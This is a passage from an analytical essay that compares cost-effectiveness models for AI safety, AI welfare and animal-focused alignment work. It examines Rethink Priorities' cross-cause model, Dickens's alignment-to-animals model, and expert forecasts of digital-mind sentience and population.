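| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Rethink Priorities attributes the negative scores to the model treating the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, but that can't fully explain losses this large. It seems more likely that the sceptical profile discards the rare runs in which a fund prevents extinction but keeps those in which it causes extinction. The AI safety fund has the largest loss under the sceptical profile, about 25 times its gain under the neutral one.

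### Worldviews and the chance of moral status

Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews at launch and gave each a credence, the probability that it is right. When a forum reader asked whether the result depended heavily on the period after 500 years, its staff agreed that it did. Any weight on that period meaningfully above zero gives catastrophe funds enormous scores. The far future does not determine the whole result, because five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, are "clueless", meaning they give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

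The method of combining worldviews also affects the allocation. In one example, an upside-sceptical worldview has 80% of the credence and a risk-neutral longtermist one has 20%. If the model allocates each worldview's share of $10 million separately, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the model instead averages the scores, biosecurity gets all of it, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than 20,000. Rethink Priorities now takes a weighted average of the allocations from six methods.

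Each worldview also includes a probability that a given kind of animal has moral status, meaning that its welfare matters at all. This is separate from its moral weight, which is how much its welfare counts if it does matter. If a chicken has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a human and a 50% chance of not suffering at all, the expected value of helping it is the same as if it certainly suffered half as much as a human. The two cases differ under a risk-averse worldview, because in the first there is a 50% chance that helping the chicken achieves nothing. Digital minds would fit naturally into this scheme, with s as their probability of moral status, but the scheme currently covers only humans and other animals.

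The weights and probabilities are set for each worldview, so they are the same for every fund. Under a single worldview, shrimp can't have a high moral weight in one animal fund's score and a low one in another's. If the team added digital minds, the AI safety fund and an AI welfare fund would share one value of s, which would prevent one of the easiest mistakes to make in a joint estimate.

### Multipliers for transformative AI

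AI could change the value of nearly every fund by speeding up research or making today's projects irrelevant. At launch, staff at Rethink Priorities therefore cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of everything except AI safety by 40%. A staff member said he got the figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI labs, and adding his own judgment, and he acknowledged that it didn't come from a rigorous model. Raising the cut to 90% moved little extra money to AI safety, and it reduced the total for catastrophic risks because it also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

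The model now has a separate multiplier for each fund. A multiplier above 1 means AI would make the fund more cost-effective, and one below 1 means AI would make it less cost-effective. The multipliers exclude the chance that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short, because Rethink Priorities models that separately.

Users would need to set a multiplier for an AI welfare fund carefully, because transformative AI would create most of the fund's beneficiaries. Suppose the simulation already assumes a 50% chance that anyone builds digital minds in large numbers. If a user then enters a multiplier of 0.5 because she isn't sure that transformative AI is coming, she discounts the fund twice for the same uncertainty, which reduces it to a quarter of its undiscounted value instead of half.

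### The time-of-perils assumption

The catastrophe estimates largely assume that we live in a time of perils, when existential risk is unusually high but will fall if we survive. If so, a project whose effects last only a few decades can be enormously valuable, because it helps us reach a long and fairly safe future.

Rethink Priorities gives two reasons for the assumption. It makes the far future easier to calculate, and many people who work on catastrophic risks believe it, so Rethink Priorities expected them to consider it a fair picture of their field. But Rethink Priorities also calls the assumption a weakness of the model, since risk might stay flat or rise and fall many times. The second reason seems weak, because the people who find the assumption plausible are the ones whose work looks best under it.

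An AI welfare fund that aimed to improve lives thousands of years from now would also depend on the time-of-perils assumption, so both estimates should use the same forecast of risk. If only the AI safety estimate assumed a time of perils, the model could count the benefits of AI safety work over a vastly longer future than the benefits of AI welfare work.

One setting in the current model, the "wash-out" factor, could help here. Each worldview has one for each period, which Rethink Priorities uses to account for effects that fade and for a future smaller than the team assumed. Because the factors are set by worldview, a user who thinks the far future is half as large can halve every fund's far-future effects at once. But a single factor can't separate human lives from digital ones, so it wouldn't help someone whose doubts are only about the digital population.

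### Whose life-years does the model count?

The model counts the long-run value of averting a catastrophe as human life-years "enabled", which Rethink Priorities defines as years lived by people born later. These years have their own moral weight, separate from that of the life-years of people whom a fund saves. This weight can be low in a worldview that places little value on creating new people.

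10³² human life-years is too many for a population that stays on Earth. Ten billion people living for as long as the universe has existed so far would accumulate only about 10²⁰. The figure is also an expected gain, so it has presumably already been reduced to reflect the small chance that a fund changes the outcome. It must therefore assume a future in which people settle space on a huge scale.

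The model does not explicitly include digital minds in that future. It has no outcome measure, moral weight or probability of moral status for them. Some of the "human" years could still belong to digital people, much as users of the 2023 model could include them in a star's population. If so, the model treats them as certainly sentient and values a year of their lives the same as a year of human life.

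There is a similar gap for animals. At launch, Rethink Priorities scored catastrophe funds only in years of human life and animal funds in years of suffering avoided. Under a worldview that gives weight to chickens, the score for a campaign against cages therefore includes the hens it helps, but the score for a biosecurity fund omits the chickens that people will farm if humanity survives. For anyone who thinks most of those chickens will have bad lives, the biosecurity score is too high. The launch announcement says the team may extend the measures to cover more effects across causes.

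### Separate simulations

Shared moral weights don't ensure consistent empirical assumptions. The chance of survival, the number of digital minds and their quality of life would all be set in the simulations, and Rethink Priorities describes a separate distribution of results for each fund. One simulation could assume that digital minds will thrive and another that they will suffer, and the results of both would be evaluated under every worldview despite their inconsistent baselines.

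Separate distributions also lose the correlation between funds. They show how often the AI safety fund does a great deal of good, and how often an AI welfare fund would, but not whether both do so in the same scenarios. A risk-neutral donor can ignore this, because the expected value of two grants is the sum of their expected values. A risk-averse donor who splits her money between the funds would want to know whether both are likely to fail together, which she can't learn from the current structure.

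The interaction term is missing for a similar reason. Each fund's cost-effectiveness falls as that fund receives money, but it doesn't change when other funds receive money. A large grant to AI safety would not raise the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI welfare work, although it would make the future of digital minds a little more secure. This hardly matters at the assumed budget of $200 million, because the interaction between ordinary grants is tiny.

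Rethink Priorities lists "interaction effects" among the model's limitations, by which it means that one funder may attract or crowd out another, and that a clumsy campaign may damage its allies' chances of changing a policy. These effects could be important, especially in AI policy, but modelling them wouldn't remove the overlap in beneficiaries.

### Adding a fund for digital minds

The comparison between funds would be wrong if an AI welfare fund were added in the same way as the animal funds, with a new outcome measure, such as years of digital suffering averted, and a new probability of moral status. This is because the catastrophe funds would stay unchanged.

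The invented example from the first section gives an idea of the size of the error. It has 10 units of human welfare and 90 of potential digital welfare at an average quality of 0.4, and its alignment programme raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If there is only a 50% chance that the digital minds are sentient, the value of the welfare programme halves, from 14.4 to 7.2. The value of the alignment programme depends on how the model counts digital lives.

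| How the alignment estimate counts digital lives | Alignment | AI welfare | AI welfare per unit of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.20 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Treats them as human lives | 2.00 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Uses the same sentience and quality as the welfare estimate | 0.56 | 7.2 | 12.9 |

Only the last row compares the programmes on equal terms. Leaving digital lives out of the alignment estimate makes AI welfare work look nearly three times as good as it should, while treating them as human lives makes it look less than a third as good as it should.

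The first error, leaving digital lives out, has no upper limit. Newberry's ratio for a civilisation that stays on Earth is 10,000 units of potential digital welfare for every unit of human welfare. At that ratio, the error would make AI welfare work look about 2,000 times too good relative to alignment. The second error can't exceed a factor of five in this example, because at worst it replaces an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with 1. A modeller who had to choose between them should therefore worry more about leaving digital minds out.

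Errors of this size could easily redirect money. In Rethink Priorities' examples, the biosecurity and nuclear funds have almost equal scores, and under a risk-neutral longtermist worldview, they receive $60 million and $40 million of a $100 million budget. The AI safety fund scores about a tenth as much and gets nothing. If AI safety and AI welfare were competing for money under that worldview, a threefold error in one of their scores could determine which received the first grant.

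To avoid this, Rethink Priorities would have to add digital life-years to every estimate of the value of averting catastrophe, including those for biosecurity and nuclear weapons. It would also have to use the same forecast of digital population, quality of life and survival in every simulation. The welfare fund's measure could be the improvement in digital lives that will exist anyway. Added life-years and improvements to existing lives would need separate moral weights, to allow for worldviews that reject the total view.

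If digital minds are not sentient, the welfare programme in the example achieves nothing, while the alignment programme still protects human lives worth 0.20. Under a risk-averse worldview that penalises grants for having no effect, AI welfare work would therefore lose more value than alignment work, even though the chance of sentience is the same for both funds.

### Why the team leaves out second-order effects

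In the comments on the launch announcement, Vasco Grilo asked why the model ignores soil animals. He estimates that campaigns to free hens from cages affect ants and termites much more than chickens, because hens kept in different conditions need different amounts of feed, and so different amounts of farmland. He doesn't know whether the effect is good or bad.

Staff at Rethink Priorities replied that they leave out second-order effects for now. They are deeply uncertain about the size and direction of these effects and have no framework for analysing them comprehensively and equally across all interventions. A staff member thought it would be irresponsible to speculate without such a framework about how these effects would change the recommendations.

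Grilo answered that the team could use very wide ranges of values and pointed out that it already models effects more than 500 years away. Nick Laing drew the opposite conclusion and would model neither. The staff defended the difference by saying that researchers already have frameworks for valuing catastrophe prevention and at least agree that the end of civilisation would be bad. That is a good practical reason for starting with catastrophes. But Grilo is right that uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving an effect out, especially in a model with risk-averse worldviews. An effect equally likely to be good or bad may add nothing to the average and still make a project much riskier.

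Digital minds are among the main intended beneficiaries of alignment work, so the exclusion of indirect effects should not apply to them, even though nobody knows how many there will be or how well they will fare. Counting them only for an AI welfare fund would also conflict with Rethink Priorities' aim of treating all interventions equally. The team plans to add flow-through effects, its term for indirect and downstream impacts, later in 2026.

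## Dickens's model of alignment and alignment to animals

Rethink Priorities simulates each fund separately, so its model can't represent a project that is valuable only if another project succeeds. Dickens (2026) built a much smaller model around that kind of dependence in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*. It compares general alignment work with work on making an aligned AI good for animals. Dickens doesn't model digital minds directly, though he thinks many ways of making AI good for animals would help other non-humans too. His model still seems to be the closest published analogue to a joint estimate for alignment and AI welfare.

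He posted it during the Effective Altruism Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), when users voted on whether AI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals.

### One place for each outcome

Dickens uses "solving alignment" to mean getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. Alignment to animals means choosing a goal that includes their welfare. In a comment, he says this second problem is technically easy once somebody has solved the first, but socially hard because many people won't want an AI that cares about animals.

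Work on alignment to animals therefore helps only if alignment succeeds and the aligned AI would have been bad for animals by default. If alignment fails, nobody can choose the AI's goals, and if an aligned AI would be good for animals by default, there is no problem to solve. Dickens puts the chance of solving alignment at 12% and the chance that an aligned AI is good for animals by default at 70%, which gives probabilities for three possible outcomes.

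| Outcome | Chance | Value for animals | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 88% | 0 | Nobody |
| Alignment succeeds, good default | 8.4% | 1 | General alignment work |
| Alignment succeeds, bad default | 3.6% | −b, or 1 if the animal work succeeds | Alignment work takes the loss of b; animal work gets the gain of 1 + b |

Here b is how bad the bad outcome is, compared with how good the good one is. Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds, g the chance of a good default, and q the chance that the animal work succeeds, which starts at about zero because almost nobody has spent money on it. The benefits to animals are then

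value of alignment work = Δp(g − (1 − g)b)

value of animal work = p(1 − g)(1 + b)Δq

These are the earlier formulas Δp(H + Dw) and pDΔw in another form. The human term H is missing, D is 1, and the average quality w is g − (1 − g)b, which is about 0.69 with Dickens's inputs.

No gain appears in both formulas, and both start from the same p and q. If an animal advocate credited her field with every future that is good for animals, she would claim the full 12%, more than three times the 3.6% that her field can change. The formulas omit the interaction term, Δp(1 − g)(1 + b)Δq, but this causes no error here because Dickens never adds the two values.

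### Inputs and results

The 12% comes from a separate estimate. Dickens thinks solving alignment could cost anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it costs more than $32 billion. He then estimates how much people will spend, and finds a 12% chance that this exceeds the cost. His own guess would have been a little higher, perhaps 20%.

The other inputs are mostly intuition, as Dickens acknowledges. He gives 90% intervals for three of them. He estimates that alignment to animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve than alignment in general, and that each dollar spent on it has the effect of 1 to 10 dollars because early work attracts more people and money to the field. He applies no field-building multiplier to general alignment work because that field is already well known. He puts b between 0.01 and 0.1 because he expects a good future to be optimised for flourishing,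 which would make it far better than the bad future is bad.

With these inputs, a dollar spent on alignment to animals buys 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar spent on alignment, with a 90% interval of 0.22 to 5.1. Progress here is already discounted for the chance that the animal work turns out to be useless. If only the benefit to animals counts, a dollar spent on the animal work does 2.7 times as much good, with an interval of 0.34 to 7.9.

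Both results can be reproduced by assuming the ranges are lognormal, meaning bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The average multiplier is then 4.04 and the average cost advantage is 12.1, so the first ratio averages 4.04 × 12.1 × 0.12 × 0.3 = 1.76. Multiplying by (1 + b)/(g − (1 − g)b), which is about 1.51, gives the second result, 2.7. A few very favourable runs pull the first average up. The median is about 1.1, so the ratio for progress per dollar is above 1 in only slightly more than half of runs.

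The result depends on the field-building multiplier. When Dickens sets it to 1, general alignment work becomes 1.5 times as good for animals as work aimed specifically at them. He concedes that neglected subfields of alignment deserve a multiplier too.

The 2.7 also omits alignment's benefits to humans, which favors the animal work. If securing the human future is worth h times as much as a good future for animals, then at the default inputs alignment work matches the animal work once h reaches about 1.15. A reader who thinks the human future matters slightly more than the animals' future should therefore prefer alignment work, but one who expects the future to contain vastly more animals than people probably shouldn't.

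Dickens takes the result as weak evidence that alignment to animals is not dramatically better than alignment. Since he already preferred campaigning for a pause in AI development to marginal alignment research, he concludes that a pause campaign is also better than alignment to animals. That follows only if a pause campaign beats alignment research by more than alignment to animals does.

### Pessimism about current methods

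Dickens admits that he treats the inputs as independent although some of them come from the same beliefs. He set p low because he thinks today's main alignment methods probably won't work. He thinks those methods would probably be bad for animals if they did work, but he still set g high because, if they fail, any success must come from a deeper method, which he expects to be better for animals. Someone with more faith in current methods should therefore raise p and lower g.

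An invented example shows how this dependence favours the animal work. Suppose Dickens gives equal weight to two views. On the pessimistic view p is 4% and g is 85%, and on the optimistic view p is 20% and g is 55%. The averages are still 12% and 70%. But the chance of an aligned AI that is bad for animals is 0.6% on the first view and 9% on the second. That averages 4.8%, a third higher than the 3.6% from multiplying the averages. The animal work's advantage therefore rises from 2.7 to about 3.6. Without field-building, alignment's lead shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1. The animal work gains because it matters most in worlds where crude methods succeed.

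Dickens needs this correction only if his 70% is a plain average over views. If it is the chance of a good default given that alignment has succeeded, then 0.12 × 0.3 is simply the chance of an aligned AI that is bad for animals, and he doesn't have to assume independence at all. (In the invented example that conditional chance is 60%, because most of the successes happen on the optimistic view.)

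A post from the following day, *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, shows that Dickens's 70% figure already reflects the link between how alignment succeeds and how animals fare. Dickens gives a 30% chance to worlds where humanity pauses or AI takes a long time, so that people can solve alignment "the hard way", and an 80% chance that such a solution is good for animals. He gives a 15% chance to worlds where something like current techniques works, and a 50% chance that this is good for animals. Weighting the two routes by their probabilities gives (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5)/0.45 = 70%.

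But those weights imply that alignment is solved in 45% of worlds, while the chance in the model is 12%. The 15% for current techniques alone exceeds the model's total. If current techniques instead succeed in 15% of worlds and the hard way adds only 5%, the total is 20%, which is his own intuitive figure, and g falls to 57.5%. The chance of an aligned AI that is bad for animals more than doubles, to 8.5%. On those numbers, the animal work is 7.8 times as good for animals as alignment work, and still 1.9 times as good with no field-building. His credences are only approximate, but making them consistent nearly triples the animal work's advantage.

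Dickens also describes a correlation that favours alignment work. He thinks the alignment techniques that are more likely to work are also more likely to be good for animals. This makes outcomes that are good for humans but bad for animals less likely, and a donor who cares about animals can choose her alignment research accordingly. If she funds only work with an 80% chance of a good default, each success is worth about 0.79 to animals instead of 0.69, and the animal work's advantage drops to 2.3. Dickens points out that the field spends most of its effort on the less promising techniques, so these figures may fit a careful donor's spending better than the average alignment dollar.

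Other people would start from a very different g. Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, puts the chance that AI goes well for animals if it goes well for humans at about 30%. He expects an aligned AI to absorb roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. If g were 30% instead of 70%, the animal work would be nearly 16 times as good for animals as alignment work. The two figures aren't quite interchangeable, because he counts AI as going well for humans if they are no worse off than now, but as going well for animals only if their lives become both better than today and good on balance.

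### What counts as a bad outcome

Dickens calls b the biggest uncertainty in the model. He says one could justify a value of 100 or more if an aligned AI might spread wild animal suffering across the universe, and that such a value would make the animal work look much more cost-effective.

| b | Value to animals of each alignment success | Advantage of the animal work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.69 | 2.7 |
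| 1 | 0.40 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 53 |
| 10 | −2.30 | No ratio, because alignment work harms animals |

Once b exceeds about 2.33, solving alignment is bad for animals in expectation, and a ratio is no longer meaningful. An animal advocate then has to ask whether she wants alignment to succeed before the animal problem is solved. Reporting only a ratio would hide this, so a joint model for digital minds should report the two values separately.

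The model treats misaligned AI as neutral for animals. Dickens thinks it would most likely be better for them than the present, since an AI that wiped out wild animals would also end their suffering, but it might instead increase suffering enormously. If a takeover is worth u to animals, the benefit of each alignment success changes from 0.69 to 0.69 − u, while the value of the animal work stays the same. The animal work's advantage therefore rises to 3.8 if u is 0.2 and falls to about 1.5 if u is −0.5. The model also assigns a value of zero to worlds where nobody builds a superintelligence, although farming might continue in them.

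The result also depends on sorting outcomes into only good and bad. Dickens acknowledges that real outcomes would vary in value by many orders of magnitude, but in his model a good default leaves nothing to improve. Suppose that half of the good defaults are only half as good as they could be, and that the animal work could fix those as well. Each alignment success is then worth 0.51, the animal work can add 0.49 to each instead of 0.31, and its advantage doubles to 5.6.

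The model may overestimate the value of the animal work because it assumes that this work never affects p. Eckerström Liedholm worries about a trade-off between alignment methods that work in a basic sense and methods that would produce an ideal AI but probably won't work. An AI that gave full weight to very numerous small animals might also treat humanity as negligible. One commenter on Dickens's post argues instead that concern for all sentient beings would be simpler to instil than concern for humans alone, and would protect humans as well. A small reduction in p would be enough to cancel the benefit to animals. If a project raised q by 10 percentage points but lowered p from 12% to about 11.5%, animals would gain nothing, even before counting the loss to humans.

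### Equal shares or the next dollar

Dickens gives every dollar an equal share of the credit for a solution. If alignment costs $10 billion to solve, each dollar gets one ten-billionth of the credit, whether it was spent first or last. He says in a footnote that we really care about the chance that extra money tips the problem from unsolved to solved, but that modelling this directly "made the math weird".

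Cotton-Barratt, in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works out the marginal version. He assumes that a problem has an unknown difficulty, and that we solve it once spending reaches that level and not before. If we don't know even the order of magnitude, a reasonable approximation is that every doubling of spending has the same chance of success. When the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, and people have spent z so far, the next dollar had a chance of success, as judged before the work began, of

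1 / (z × ln(y/x))

The money already spent appears directly in the formula, but the difficulty appears only inside a logarithm. The simplest form of Cotton-Barratt's estimate divides by ln(y/z), where z is the money already spent and y is the level of spending by which we would expect a solution. If y is a hundred times z, the logarithm is 4.6. If the problem is ten times harder, y is a thousand times z and the logarithm is 6.9. A dollar therefore achieves a third less on the harder problem, whereas under equal shares it would achieve a tenth as much.

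This would change Dickens's comparison a good deal, because his model includes the cost of each problem but not what people have spent on it. His earlier argument for the animal work was that hardly anybody funds it. In a September 2025 report, Dickens put its share at under 5% of AI safety resources, and *The state of the AIxAnimals field* finds only one small organisation doing direct work. If the animal field ended up with 5% of alignment's money, and both totals were large enough for success to be possible, the next dollar spent on animal work would be about 20 times as likely to solve its problem as the next dollar spent on alignment. Replacing the average cost advantage of 12.1 with 20, with no field-building, makes the two kinds of work almost equally good for animals. With a 1% share, the animal work would be more than five times as good for them as alignment work.

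However, the marginal formula breaks down when funding is close to zero. At the low end of Dickens's ranges, alignment to animals costs about $33 million. If the field never raises that much, no single dollar changes the outcome. The first dollars are then valuable mainly for the money they attract, so the multiplier that Dickens treats as a bonus may account for nearly all of their value.

Equal shares also hide a link between the two problems. Dickens defines the cost of the animal problem as a fraction of the cost of alignment, then says the cost of alignment cancels and so doesn't affect the output. But people will solve alignment mostly in worlds where it is cheap, and in those worlds the animal problem is cheap too. For example, alignment might cost $2 billion with a probability of 12%, in which case we solve it, and $200 billion otherwise, in which case we fail. If the animal problem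 costs a tenth as much, it costs $200 million in the only worlds where solving it matters. A dollar spent on either problem earns credit only in those worlds, so the 12% applies to both and drops out of the ratio. Dickens's outputs fit a formula that applies the 12% only to the animal work, which makes that work look about eight times worse than it should.

The model also leaves out the chance that the animal field will raise enough money to solve its own problem. If that chance were also 12%, the two omissions would cancel and the published figures would stand. With Dickens's other inputs, animal work is better for animals as long as its field has more than about a 5% chance of raising enough, or 18% without field-building. That chance seems more useful to argue about than the cost of alignment.

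The multiplier reintroduces double counting if anyone adds up the donors' credit. Suppose alignment to animals costs $1 billion, and an early donor's $250 million draws in the other $750 million. With a multiplier of 4, the early donor claims credit for the whole solution. The later donors, taking credit in proportion to their dollars, claim three-quarters of it, so the claims add up to 175% of one success. The early donor's claim may still be right for her own decision, provided the later money would otherwise have done nothing comparable. Cotton-Barratt notes that extra funding can also drive other funders away, which Dickens's range of 1 to 10 leaves out.

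### Putting digital minds in place of animals

The conditional structure would carry over to digital minds, but the 70% wouldn't. Dickens gives two reasons for the 70%. A robustly aligned AI might have to adopt some general form of human values, which would include compassion for animals. And an aligned AI would probably rebuild the Earth to use its resources fully, which would end wild animal suffering even if nobody intended it. The first reason could also apply to digital minds, but the second works against them, because an AI making full use of the Earth's resources might run as many digital workers as it could.

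The number of digital minds would also differ between outcomes. Dickens measures good and bad futures on a single scale, which is tolerable for animals because their existence doesn't depend on how anyone designs an AI. But developers and their AI systems would decide how many digital minds to create and whether to build them in a way that makes them sentient. Each branch of the model therefore needs its own number of digital minds and its own probability that they are sentient.

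Suppose, again with invented numbers, that futures with a bad default contain ten times as many digital minds as the good ones, because nobody restricts copying. With Dickens's other inputs, each alignment success is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.58 to digital minds. Alignment becomes harmful to them once b exceeds 0.23, compared with 2.33 for animals. The value of welfare work now depends on how it succeeds, which a single parameter for "solving" the problem doesn't capture. If welfare work gives all those minds good lives, it gains 0.3 × 10 × 1.04 = 3.12 and is about 32 times as cost-effective as alignment work. If it persuades people not to create them, it gains only 0.12 and is about 1.2 times as cost-effective.

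The chance that AI systems are sentient could cancel out of the comparison if it were the same in every future and only digital welfare counted. It doesn't cancel if alignment methods affect it, because if a method happened to produce AI systems without feelings, AI welfare work would have nothing to improve in the futures that method secured.

Finally, the first row of the model, which assigns zero value when alignment fails, would need to change. Some digital minds may live before anyone knows whether alignment has succeeded, and AI welfare work could help them either way. A takeover might also leave behind a large population of digital minds, including the AI that carried it out, so a value of zero in 88% of cases would be a much stronger assumption for digital minds than for animals.

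## Forecasts of sentience and population as shared inputs

The worked examples used invented values for s, the chance that digital minds are sentient, and D, the welfare they could have if they are. Researchers have made forecasts that bear on both, though with a good deal of guesswork. Even a poor guess can still be useful for comparing alignment work with AI welfare work if both estimates use the same guess, because an error in s or D then pushes both estimates in the same direction.

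### What the experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people from February and March 2025. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to ignore any whose capacity for welfare was much lower than a human's.

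| Statement | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will eventually create one | 73% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% |
| by 2040 | 40% |
| by 2050 | 50% |
| by 2100 | 65% |

In the model, s is the chance that the systems making up most of the digital population are sentient, and neither the 90% nor the 73% measures this. The 90% is the chance that a digital mind is possible in principle in any kind of computer system. The 73% is the chance that anyone ever creates at least one, so a future with one conscious brain simulation and a trillion unconscious chatbots would count. The value of s depends on what kind of systems make up most of the population. Participants gave a median of 88% that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences, and 70% for machine-learning systems, which they thought much more likely to produce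 the first digital mind.

The 73% also includes the risk of catastrophe. When participants explained their timing forecasts, the obstacle they mentioned most often was a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from creating digital minds. If a modeller sets s to 0.71, the average forecast that someone will create one, and multiplies it by p = 0.8 to value AI welfare work, she discounts for catastrophe twice. On average, participants gave an 86% chance that digital minds are possible, which implies about an 82% chance that someone creates them if they are possible. If catastrophe explained all of the remaining 18%, the 0.71 would already include the whole risk, and multiplying by 0.8 would wrongly remove a fifth of the welfare estimate. In both formulas, s has to be the chance of sentience given that we survive.

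Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. But they cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which also gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. Selection may therefore have had little effect on the median forecast, though it could still have excluded most of the people who think the whole idea is confused.

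The survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that at least matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Of the participants who answered, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, and the median probability of digital minds arriving first was 27.5%. Caviola and Saad suggest that this may partly reflect confidence that AGI is near and greater uncertainty about when digital minds will arrive, rather than a firm belief that consciousness has to come later. If digital minds do arrive only after AGI, few of them will live before misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, so most of the beneficiaries of AI welfare work will owe their existence partly to alignment.

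When forecasting growth, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecasts had digital minds together reaching the welfare capacity of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Some participants expected much slower growth. Even without those who answered "never", the average forecast was 89 years to reach the capacity of a billion humans and nearly 500 to reach that of a trillion.

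Welfare capacity corresponds to D because it measures how well or badly the minds could fare. For w, Caviola and Saad asked whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one. The average answer was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral, and about 20% of participants expected a negative total. This suggests mild optimism, but we can't tell from such a scale whether w is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

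### Numbers of minds and amounts of welfare

Shiller counts individuals instead of welfare capacity. A system counts, whether or not it is conscious, if it has enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and develop, and general intelligence. For the demand-based half of his estimate, he adds separate forecasts for each use, from virtual friends to robot pets.

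| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of 97.5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 42.5 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion |

An expected-value model requires the means, which for 2050 are nine times the medians. Virtual friends and other social systems contribute most to the medians, while AI workers and the inhabitants of simulated worlds contribute most to the means because they would be very numerous in a few unlikely scenarios.

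Shiller acknowledges that demand for one use may be correlated with demand for another. Correlation doesn't affect the sum of the means, but the last column is correct only if every use reaches its upper limit in the same scenario. That could happen if a single cause, such as wide acceptance of person-like AI, raised demand for all of them. If the uses were independent, demand would hardly ever be high for all of them at once, and the true 97.5th percentile of the total would probably be much lower.

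He estimates supply by multiplying the world's AI computing capacity by the share that might run digital minds, which he puts between 0.001% and 10%, and dividing the result by the computation each mind needs. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations a second in 2045. If 0.01% of this capacity runs digital minds, and each needs no more computation than a small language model, there could be 2.24 billion of them. But if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, the same share of capacity could run only about 3 million.

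The number of minds can therefore vary 700-fold with no change in hardware. In *Increasing the welfare of soil animals will remain much more cost-effective*, Grilo (2025) avoids this problem by estimating welfare per operation. He suspects that when there are more digital minds, each will tend to have less welfare, so their number may be a poor guide to their total welfare. He assumes that a digital system gets as much welfare from each operation as a fully healthy human does. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to 3.17 × 10⁻²³ quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, or years in full health) per operation. He guesses that the true figure for AI is lower, since AI systems may not be sentient, but he offers no number and says he doesn't know any principled way to find one.

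At Grilo's rate, the digital minds in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2045 would have the welfare capacity of about 3 million people, whether one counts 3 million minds or 2.24 billion. This is far below the trillion humans in the survey. To match a trillion humans at the same rate, the minds would need 10²⁷ operations a second, about thirty times the total capacity in that scenario. One argument in the survey responses was that we might have that much effective capacity once better algorithms get more out of each chip. AI might also speed up hardware progress, which Shiller's scenarios leave out. The trillion-human forecast seems to need at least one of these developments, so it mainly describes worlds where AI advances very quickly.

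Grilo uses his rate to argue that digital welfare is a poor use of money for now. With the best hardware available in 2023, a QALY of digital welfare would cost about $7,500. He estimated that the best way he knew to help soil animals was 530 million times as cost-effective. The price of computation would have to halve 29 times to close the gap, which would take about 61 years at the recent pace.

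But Grilo is estimating the cost of creating happy digital lives, which means paying for the computation. AI welfare work improves lives that other people will pay to run, so its cost needn't depend on the price of chips. Caviola raised this in a comment, asking about norms and policies that could prevent suffering decades from now. Grilo replied that after so many halvings the world would be too different for us to influence. That is a real difficulty, but it concerns how much we can influence the future, which his calculation of welfare per dollar doesn't address. He has also become very unsure whether soil animals have good or bad lives, and whether the intervention he studied increases or decreases their numbers, so the other side of his comparison is no longer secure.

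### Causes that the forecasts share

The participants' written explanations suggest that entering s, D, p and w as four separate guesses would be a mistake, because the same few causes affect nearly all of them.

AGI timing is an obvious shared input. If AGI comes early, it will probably make digital minds easier to create and speed up the production of chips to run them on, so D will be larger. There will also be less time to solve alignment and to agree on how to treat digital minds, so p and w may well be lower.

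Hardware affects how suddenly the population could grow, because the chips used to train the first digital mind may be able to run many copies of it. Participants raised this when considering a ban on creating digital minds until 2040. Most leaned towards thinking the ban would be good, and only 8 of 65 thought it would be bad. A ban might require a wider slowdown in AI, which would give more time for alignment and raise p. But the ban would also let computing power build up, so a far larger population could appear as soon as it ended, before any institutions were ready.

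A catastrophe that destroyed data centres and chip factories would reduce the digital population as well as the human one. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey also thought that a large digital population could make a catastrophe more likely. Methods for making AI safe could also affect how digital minds fare. An AI that shares our aims needs less coercion, which might spare it some harm, but monitoring, shutdowns and memory changes might harm a sentient system. When the survey asked whether AI safety and AI welfare work would mostly conflict or help each other, the average answer was 4.3 on a seven-point scale, slightly on the helpful side of neutral.

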